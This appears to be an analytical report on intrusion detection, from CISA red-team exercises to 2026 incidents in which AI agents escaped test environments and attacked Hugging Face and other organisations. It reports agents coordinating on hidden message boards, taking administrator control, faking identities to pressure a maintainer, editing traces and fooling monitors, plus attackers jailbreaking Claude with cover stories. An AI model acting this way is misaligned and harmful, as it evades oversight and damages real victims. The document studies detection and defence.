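CISA's red teams attack real organisations with the agreement of a few insiders, called trusted agents, while the rest of the staff defend the network as usual. The red team first tries to get in and stay hidden. Defenders who find something suspicious can ask the red team, through the trusted agents, whether it is part of the exercise, so the team knows roughly what they have found.

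The organisation that CISA attacked in 2022 had good defences by most standards, but it was much better at keeping attackers out than at noticing one who had got in. It regularly tested its security, including with staged attacks, and invested in fixing what the tests revealed. CISA's red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, and failed to crack any of the passwords of 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use). It got in by deceiving employees with tailored emails, then took over a directory server and reached machines at several sites. A request for a second login code kept it out of one of the most sensitive systems. In the months when the team was trying to stay hidden, nobody asked about any of its activity.

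CISA (2024) describes a longer exercise, a 2023 attack on a large federal agency under SILENTSHIELD, a programme that imitates state-backed intruders. After five months the red team told the agency's SOC that it was inside the network. By then the team had taken over the agency's main Windows network, used it to reach another organisation, and begun to imitate less skilled attackers in the hope of being noticed.

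The agency's tools and staff had detected parts of the attack during those five months. Its EDR software quarantined several of the team's programs, including the one that had arrived by email, but the defenders did not always review such alerts as part of their daily routine. When a fault in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon, no tool flagged it as unusual. System administrators investigated suspicious network behaviour for weeks without the SOC's knowledge. Forensic staff wrote a report on the break-in to one group of servers but did not find out how far the intruders had gone from there.

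CISA counts the team as undetected, although several people had a piece of the evidence and at least some of them understood that someone had broken into particular servers. Nobody recognised the larger intrusion. It lasted five months, longer than the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, and ended only because the intruders announced themselves.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes the third exercise, in which the defenders had help almost from the start. The red team first tried to enter another infrastructure organisation by email. A security control stopped the attempt and the EDR software raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then got in through a hidden access program that an earlier security test had left on a web server. It reported the program to the organisation at once because the weakness was so serious.

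The defenders took the website off the internet. A week later, they declared an incident after working out that the intruder had used the website to reach the internal network. Over several weeks they cut off most of the red team's access, leaving it with a foothold on only four machines. The trusted agents and the red team then agreed that the defenders should stop intervening and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. It is unknown how the exercise would have ended without that agreement.

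The same defenders did much better on Linux machines than on Windows machines. On Linux, they compared activity with what was normal, noticed an administrator's key in use at odd times, and traced the team's movements from records of network traffic. On Windows, they missed the team's takeover of a directory server and the forged logins that followed. The team also stayed undetected for several months on some older machines that had no EDR software. The warning had concerned a Linux server, so the defenders may have looked hardest where they knew there was a problem. CISA attributes the failures on Windows to poor identity monitoring, an area where Crowley's survey also suggests that many security teams are weak.

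### Thirteen attempts to be noticed

Towards the end of the 2022 exercise and the one reported in November 2024, the red teams stopped hiding and performed 13 actions meant to provoke a response. The table combines closely related actions.

| Staged action | 2022 exercise | Exercise reported in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for open services inside the network | No reaction | No sign that anyone identified it |
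| Mass collection of data on accounts and machines | Host isolated and sent for forensic examination | Tool identified, one outside address blocked for a time |
| 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data sent out | No reaction | Probably blocked at first; a second attempt worked, and defenders cut the team's access hours later |
| Workstation contacts an outside machine without encryption | No reaction | Traffic blocked, source apparently not identified |
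| Administrators locked out of their accounts | No reaction | Accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically |
| New local administrator accounts (two actions) | No reaction | Rights removed automatically, no detection |
| New account with control of the whole domain | No reaction | Alert existed but was switched off |
| Movement between machines with administrators' accounts (two actions) | No reaction | None identified |
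| Directory server contacts an outside machine | No reaction | None identified |
| Well-known malicious file on a directory server | Removed by antivirus software | Removed automatically |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it; staff then found every affected machine |

People responded to at most two of the 13 actions in 2022 and at most four of the 13 in the later exercise. That is at most six of 26, or 23 per cent, even though the attackers wanted the defenders to see these actions. According to CISA's summary of the 2022 exercise, the organisation detected nothing even in this phase, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a host was isolated.

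The later organisation may have scored better partly because its defenders had already spent weeks chasing a red team. CISA also cautions that the team could not see everything the organisation did in response, so the true number of reactions could be a little higher.

Automatic tools removed the malicious file in both exercises, but there is no sign that either security team investigated how it got there. According to CISA, a known attack tool on a directory server should prompt an urgent investigation. A fault as small as the switched-off alert can cause a serious miss. Once the organisation turned the alert on, the red team created another account with the same powers, and this time the alert appeared on the defenders' screen.

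### How typical are these failures?

Three published exercises can't establish a general detection rate. CISA publishes such cases for the lessons in them, so it may be less likely to publish one in which the organisation expelled the red team on the second day. Only the 2022 and 2023 exercises fairly tested whether defenders would find a hidden team by themselves, and the defenders failed both times. Even if CISA had picked those two organisations at random, two failures would not rule out a fairly high detection rate. If defenders in general caught 78 per cent of such teams, they would still miss two in a row about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

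CISA says in its November 2024 report that, across a wider set of cases, its red teams commonly gain access to the Windows directory, which controls accounts and permissions, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. This suggests the published failures were not rare exceptions.

The teams had advantages over most intruders. They were skilled professionals, could work for months without fearing arrest, and didn't need to do the kind of damage that would expose them. They also accepted limits that a real intruder wouldn't, such as reporting serious weaknesses to the victim and stopping on an agreed date. An AI agent might be clumsier or more persistent than these teams, and trials with AI attackers test that more directly. The exercises are between two and four years old, and automated responses like the one in Prinos and Brush's laboratory might stop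 some of the same activity today.

The Pentagon tests its networks far more often than CISA tests any one organisation. Its test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has long assessed how military commands cope with red teams. In fiscal year 2018 DOT&E reported that red teams were more often having trouble breaking in or keeping their access, although it did not think defenders were improving faster than their likely enemies. By fiscal year 2022 DOT&E had concluded that years of assessments supported assuming that intruders were already inside the Pentagon's networks. It added that well-trained, experienced defenders could make a real difference to whether a command continued its mission under attack.

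These are broad judgements from many exercises, and they don't show what share of attacks defenders noticed. The most recent edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), rates 6 of 12 weapons and other military systems as survivable, 2 as partly survivable and 4 as not survivable, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. A system can be rated poorly whether or not its operators notice the attack, so the ratings are little evidence of how often defenders detect attacks.

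DOT&E's reports are more useful on how an exercise's design affects its result. Ordinary military exercises last one or two weeks. DOT&E explained in fiscal year 2021 that it also paid for much longer operations, because red teams with more time can work more stealthily and find weaknesses that a short exercise would miss. A team with a week to reach its target has to hurry, so defenders who catch it may learn little about their chances against a patient intruder.

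Staged attacks may also overstate how well defenders would do against a capable state, whose attackers may be more skilled than the testers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal year 2019, drew on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and more than 60 tests of equipment. It described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the best state attackers, and warned that tests against a weaker opponent could leave commanders falsely confident. Four years later, DOT&E found that exercises were becoming more realistic but still wanted more red teams.

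### Where the chain breaks

In Picus's data, defences fail most often at turning a log entry into an alert. Of every 100 simulated attacks in 2026, 42 left no log entry, 44 left one but raised no alert, and 14 raised an alert. Defences therefore raised no alert for 76 per cent of the attacks they logged, compared with the 42 per cent of all attacks that they failed to log. In the surveys of security teams, the share of alerts that nobody investigates ranges from 28 to 63 per cent, so investigation also appears to fail less often than alerting.

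The two largest losses, however, involve nearly the same number of attacks, and poor logging contributes to both. Of the 86 attacks that raised no alert, 42 were missed because of logging problems and 44 were missed at the alerting step. If incomplete logs explain half of those 44, as they did for failures of detection rules in 2025, logging problems would account for 64 of the 86. This is a rough estimate, because the 2025 figure counts failed rules rather than simulated attacks. It does suggest that writing more detection rules would be a poor remedy in a network whose logs have gaps.

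The CISA exercises also show why the odds for a single action don't extend easily to a campaign. If defenders had a chance p of recognising each action, and each chance were independent of the others, the probability that they recognised at least one of n actions would be

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.056, an intruder who took 40 actions would have a 90 per cent chance of being discovered. The CISA teams worked in their targets' networks for months and surely took many more than 40 actions, yet two of them went undiscovered. The misses were evidently not independent. If nobody reads the EDR alerts, for example, more alerts don't make discovery more likely.

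Defenders miss fewer attacks because alerts go unread than because no alert is raised, but the unread alerts are the most frustrating because the tools had already detected the activity. In the exercise reported in November 2024, nobody read the alert about the red team's email. The SILENTSHIELD agency had no reliable routine for reading such alerts, and the federal agency that real intruders entered in July 2024 left one unread for 16 days. This problem is also relatively easy to fix. After the SILENTSHIELD team revealed itself, it helped the agency make responding quickly to EDR alerts part of its daily work, and the SOC began to spot the team's new attempts to move between machines.

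## Who noticed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face?

On 13 July 2026 Hugging Face cut off a group of AI agents that had entered its internal systems a little over two days earlier. The agents were OpenAI's and had left their test environment during a test of their hacking ability. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. About eight weeks earlier, some of its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

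This attack was real, but it is nearly as well documented as the CISA exercises because OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed timelines. It also tests whether a developer has the advantage it should have in noticing its own agents.

Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's responses on 5 and 19 July.

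### Looking for the answers to a test

The test was ExploitGym, which asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began to look elsewhere for the answers, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran inside its research network. They found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Most of the attack came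 from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### Nearly eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

An agent in a training run posted the first message on 12 May, asking the others for a file it needed. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were on the internet when they should not have been. OpenAI's August technical report mentions no attempt to stop them. In July, the leaders who handled a security incident on the same network still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

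On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of many machines for open services. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this as one of two early signals. It is the more troubling one because the responders had correctly identified both the agents and what they were doing.

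They did not conclude that it was an intrusion. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but the agents' task was to break into software, so almost anything they did had an innocent explanation. The alert would have looked much like the benign triggers that made up about half of the alerts at the research centre in Illinois. The investigation also seems to have missed the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before and created two administrator accounts.

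OpenAI's staff recognised the compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, nine days after it began, because the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The responders restoring it found an unauthorised account, unauthorised add-ons and changed settings. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. If the agents had made fewer requests, they might have kept their access for much longer.

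Responders closed the weakness they had found, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. But they didn't know that agents in separate tests had been cooperating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI's report lists no alert from its monitoring between then and 19 July, a period that includes the entire attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out by another route. There is no sign that anyone investigated the blocked attempt, just as there was none for the malicious files that antivirus software removed in the CISA exercises.

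Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected any of its data.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. It concerned unusual requests involving accounts and permissions, which security teams tend to monitor poorly. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

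By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed the test's task.

This activity was an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the one on Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on a different research model, which had found keys that the earlier agents left behind. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating this one.

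On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. At that point, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. It might well have traced the agents to OpenAI eventually, but four days earlier it had said publicly that it did not know which model was behind them.

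### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

The agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. They went from running commands on one worker, a machine that processes datasets, to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face at first gave the wrong duration for the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes the correction that the whole campaign took about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

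Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up ways to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
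| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network, reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and clearing up |
| Total | 17,613 | |

About 28 per cent of these actions came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's internal systems, so its defenders had little chance of seeing them. The other 12,699 gave the defenders far more chances than they needed. If only one in a thousand of those had raised an alert, analysts would have had about a dozen alerts to look at.

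Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry. That system detected the attack by connecting several signals. But it did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team, so the company lost time, according to Hatagale in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. Miggo, a security vendor, gives the same account. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

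noze tells it differently. In its reading, several tools produced signals, but nothing put them together while the attack was going on. The difference matters, because a system that never connects the signals needs better detection, while one that connects them and gives the result a low priority needs better rules for waking people up.

Hugging Face's accounts support Hatagale and Miggo. The company's timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, describes defenders correlating thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agent was still trying new routes. skybrian reproduces the passage in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company's statement of 16 July also credits correlation with flagging the compromise. The security team cut off the agents' network access while the agents were still active, so someone had understood what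 was happening before the attack ended. noze is right that the alert's severity was too low, but the claim that defenders never connected the signals during the attack doesn't fit this evidence.

It is harder to judge how much harm the low rating did, because Hatagale, Miggo and noze give no time for the combined alert. According to noze's timeline, the agents used one stolen credential to gain control of several clusters at 22:43 UTC on the Saturday, 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command. If the alert came that afternoon, a page might have let staff stop the agents before they took control of the clusters, but if it came on Sunday night, the delay mattered much less.

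Vectra AI, another vendor, thinks the way Hugging Face caught the intrusion is the part of the incident most applicable to other organizations. Connecting the signals exposed the intrusion, but too late to prevent serious harm. By the time Hugging Face cut the agents off, they had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They had also read five customers' datasets that appeared related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or software packages.

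### Working out what had happened

The figure of 17,600 actions is weak evidence of how well Hugging Face's own telemetry worked. The agents had attacked from a machine they had taken over, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) makes clear that the reconstruction relied on those logs, which Hugging Face then matched with its own. Few victims can expect to obtain an attacker's logs, and Hugging Face would probably have recovered much less from its own logs alone.

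Even with the logs, reconstructing the attack by hand would have been impractical. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of roughly three actions each and had AI agents analyse them. It says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the investigation, but they refused much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The agents had also encoded much of what they stole. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the rest appeared once the model had worked out the encoding. A company that relied on the simple scan would have cancelled the credentials it found and left the other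 three quarters in use.

The logs were also full of misleading material. SANS describes responders working through agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. This must have slowed the investigation, but long monologues also make an intruder easier to recognise as an AI model.

Hugging Face attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system in its statement of 16 July, three days after it had ended the intrusion and four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were or why they had broken in. The scale was also unclear for some time. Hugging Face's later timeline still refers to "an autonomous AI agent", although METR counted about 700 agents.

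### How long it took to notice

How long OpenAI took to notice depends on the starting point and on what qualifies as noticing. This table gives the number of days from five starting points to four later moments.

| Starting point | Responders trace activity to agents (27 June) | Responders recognise a compromise (5 July) | Responders start stopping the test (19 July) | OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face (20 July) |
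|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | 46 | 54 | 68 | 69 |
| Internal team sees the board and the internet access, about 26 May | 32 | 40 | 54 | 55 |
| Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory, 26 June | 1 | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | – | – | 11 | 12 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | – | – | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI had a warning for 54 days, from the internal team's observation to the start of the response, without acting on it fully. This period is not a dwell time, because the rebuild of Artifactory in early July briefly removed the agents' access. OpenAI took 9 days to recognise the first administrator-level compromise and 11 days to catch the agents after they regained internet access. For Hugging Face, the figure is at most 2.4 days, measured from the first internal information the agents obtained to their last recovered action.

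All three intervals are shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but Hugging Face still noticed after most of the harm was done. The agents had administrative access within 13 hours, whereas a human spy has often done very little after two days inside a network.

The same events look like this when sorted into the five outcomes.

| Outcome | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Yes, including the agents' messages and reasoning | Partly; the agents' own logs filled many gaps |
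| Alerted | 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | During the attack, with too low a severity |
| Noticed | 5 July for the first compromise, 19 July for the second | By 13 July |
| Noticed in time | No, because the attack on Hugging Face was already over | Partly; public models and packages were intact, but the agents had administrative access |
| Recognised as an agent's work | 27 June | By 16 July |

OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were behind the port sweep, but they did not treat what they had found as an intrusion until eight days later. Knowing that agents were responsible may have reassured them, because they thought they knew why the agents were behaving that way. In most attacks, learning that the intruder is an agent would make defenders more alarmed.

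The telemetry remained reliable. Some agents tried to erase or alter their records to fool the test's automatic scoring, but OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors use. OpenAI's failure in June was in the judgement it made after an investigation, while Hugging Face's was in getting an alert to a person. In Picus's simulations, by contrast, defences failed most often before any alert appeared. This is probably because a simulated attack gives a tool only one chance to react, while these agents' actions gave it thousands.

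### Are these two companies too unusual to learn from?

Neither company is a typical victim. An ordinary company might be less likely than OpenAI to notice the agents, because OpenAI owned them and could read their reasoning. But an ordinary company might also be more suspicious of hacking, which was normal in the test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face has far more skill with AI than most organisations, but its internal machines process datasets uploaded by outsiders, which gives attackers an unusual way in.

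OpenAI had plainer evidence of the attack than any outside defender would have, but such evidence is worth little if nobody reads it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one agent wrote during the attack that its actions against Hugging Face were "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on the agents its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests like this one.

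OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But OpenAI is making this claim with hindsight, and it has since tuned its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert would also not have been enough by itself. Staff received one on 27 June, investigated it correctly and let the test continue.

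The new rules address that decision more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that must be escalated, including unauthorised communication between agents. The list may matter more than the time limit, because the responders in June could have convinced themselves within half an hour that the activity was only a test.

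Hugging Face's experience is the better guide for a company attacked by an outside agent, though it is probably optimistic. The unusual way the agents got in made the intrusion more likely but had little effect on whether anyone would notice it. Hugging Face's language-model triage and its ability to run a large model on its own machines both helped, and most organisations have neither. The agents also weren't trying hard to go unnoticed for months, and they tried thousands of things to get the answers to a test.

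The US federal agencies in CISA's accounts also left alerts unread, so the failure to escalate isn't unique to AI companies. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had much less time to recover from the mistake.

A single incident can't establish a detection rate. The two networks are not independent cases, because the same group of agents attacked both. We know about this attack because somebody eventually noticed it, and any similar attack that nobody noticed would be missing from the evidence.

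Some of the agents' earlier activity was almost missed. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a private dataset and set up two relay programs on Hugging Face's public platform. OpenAI found no evidence of a link to the July attack. It published these details on 26 August, 92 days later, and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems in July, OpenAI might have had no reason to review their earlier activity.

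## How were the other known agent intrusions discovered?

Hugging Face's discovery led indirectly to several more. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By 24 July it had found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. By the end of the month Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

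The table compares seven intrusions and two lesser cases. No public evidence suggests that the victim was the first to notice any of the seven. Anthropic noticed six of them, usually because its own agents were responsible, and a security firm found the seventh among the attacker's files.

| Case | Type | What the agent did by itself | Time active | Who noticed first | Delay before anyone noticed |
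|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Intrusion | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Several days at least | Anthropic, whose model the attackers used | Unknown |
| Nine Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Intrusion | About 75% of remote commands | 7 to 11 weeks | Gambit Security, a security firm | At most 12 weeks |
| Test of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Intrusion | Everything | 10 to 34 hours | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months |
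| Tests of three other Claude models, from April 2026 | Three intrusions | Everything | 10 to 34 hours per run | Anthropic | Up to 16 weeks |
| Claude running commands on a server, disclosed October 2026 | Intrusion | – | – | Anthropic | – |
| Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Attempted intrusion | Everything | About 3 days | Probably a person the agent was trying to deceive | Less than 4 days |
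| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Misuse of a website | Everything | – | Anthropic | 72 days |

This list is incomplete. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Security firms including Sysdig and Symantec have reported other cases.

### A search through 141,006 test runs

The three incidents Anthropic discovered in July all happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, knew about the mistake until the search.

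In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real computers ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

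In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records (about 2 per cent). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

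None of the four agents was hard to spot by the standards of professional intruders. Anthropic describes the methods in the first three cases as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude did not try to hide what it had done in any of the four. Even so, the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had neither detected the activity nor contacted the company. Anthropic says the same of all three victims in the closing summary of its July post, although it was still trying to reach the third.

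The earliest of the three intrusions discovered in July happened in April, so it went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The January break-in went unnoticed for six to eight months. Those delays are in the same range as the 122-day median for human spies in Mandiant's cases, but spies are usually still in the network when someone finds them, whereas each of Claude's runs ended within 34 hours. After that, the victims could only find traces, and a company that Claude attacked in April may have had few logs left when Anthropic contacted it on 27 July.

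Anthropic had all the evidence from the start, including what the agents wrote as they worked, but found nothing for months because nobody was looking. OpenAI had similarly missed its agents' messages. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three cases in about a day.

Better monitoring might have caught the intrusions earlier, but the agents' written reasoning could have misled a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews records after the event, on the three July cases. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions.

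Access to the agent's reasoning helped the monitor with the research model, though it badly hurt monitoring of another agent. The monitor would have flagged the research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

Anthropic also tested the filter that its programming tool, Claude Code, uses to block dangerous actions. The filter would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's work looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. OpenAI's staff had faced the same problem on 27 June.

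Anthropic has since added a filter that runs during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the filter blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reacts if a model unexpectedly gets onto the internet. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after it knew what the behaviour looked like.

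### What a model provider can see

Anthropic was also the first to notice the 2025 espionage campaign. In mid-September it detected that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state, was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins.

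People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. Claude did most of the other work. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. This got them past Anthropic's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually triggered detection. Anthropic was in a similar position to a SOC whose alerts each have an innocent explanation, and it detected the campaign by looking at the pattern.

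Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so how quickly it was detected is unknown. The work continued across sessions lasting several days, so detection took at least that long. After the first detection, Anthropic took another ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as it went.

Anthropic's report doesn't mention any victim that had already noticed the intrusion. This is only weak evidence that none had, because Anthropic was describing what it saw in its own service, and a company that had found the intruders by itself might have had no reason to connect them with Claude.

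An attacker may also still have access to the victim's network after the provider discovers the intrusion. Banning an account stops the attacker from using it to run the model, but it doesn't cancel a stolen password or remove a hidden way into a network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. For those victims, the provider's warning was useful only if their own staff could then find the intruders.

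### Files on the attacker's server

A security firm is credited with uncovering the Mexican case, although two AI providers were in a position to see the misuse. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies. According to Live Science, the data taken included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records.

Researchers at Gambit Security learned what had happened only after they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, according to the security company Check Point. Gambit published its first account on 24 February 2026.

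Published accounts disagree slightly on the dates. Check Point describes a two-month campaign from late December to mid-February, though those dates are closer to seven weeks apart, while Live Science reports two and a half months. If the attack began at the start of December, up to twelve weeks passed before Gambit published its findings. Gambit must have known about the attack somewhat earlier, so the delay before discovery was shorter.

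It is also debatable whether this was an agent intrusion. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands sent to government computers, but that doesn't show that it chose them. A wiki entry on the firm, *Gambit Security*, lists 5,317 commands executed by AI, 1,088 prompts and 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The person was giving instructions far more often than GTG-1002's operators seem to have done, and the Claude models in Anthropic's tests worked for 10 hours or more without any instructions. The case belongs in the table because the AI did most of the work, but it is the least autonomous one there.

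SC Media also reports that the attacker first posed as part of a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws. GTG-1002 had used almost the same cover story. Splitting the work between two providers, the tactic Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, may also have helped the attacker.

According to SC Media, Gambit found that the attacker worked faster than human security teams could. That speed may explain why defenders failed to stop particular steps, but not how the campaign went weeks without public notice. Some of the agencies may have spotted an odd login or a large transfer and dealt with it quietly. If so, nobody seems to have connected it to activity at the other agencies, and the attacker continued.

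Finding an attacker's files depends on luck, as it did for Hugging Face. An attacker could run the same campaign and keep a firm like Gambit from finding any files by storing them more carefully or deleting them.

### Three days at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the quickest discovery among the organisations running their own agents. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

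AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. The activity began on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse and intentionally given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape the test environment to get online.

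In the most serious sequence of actions, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

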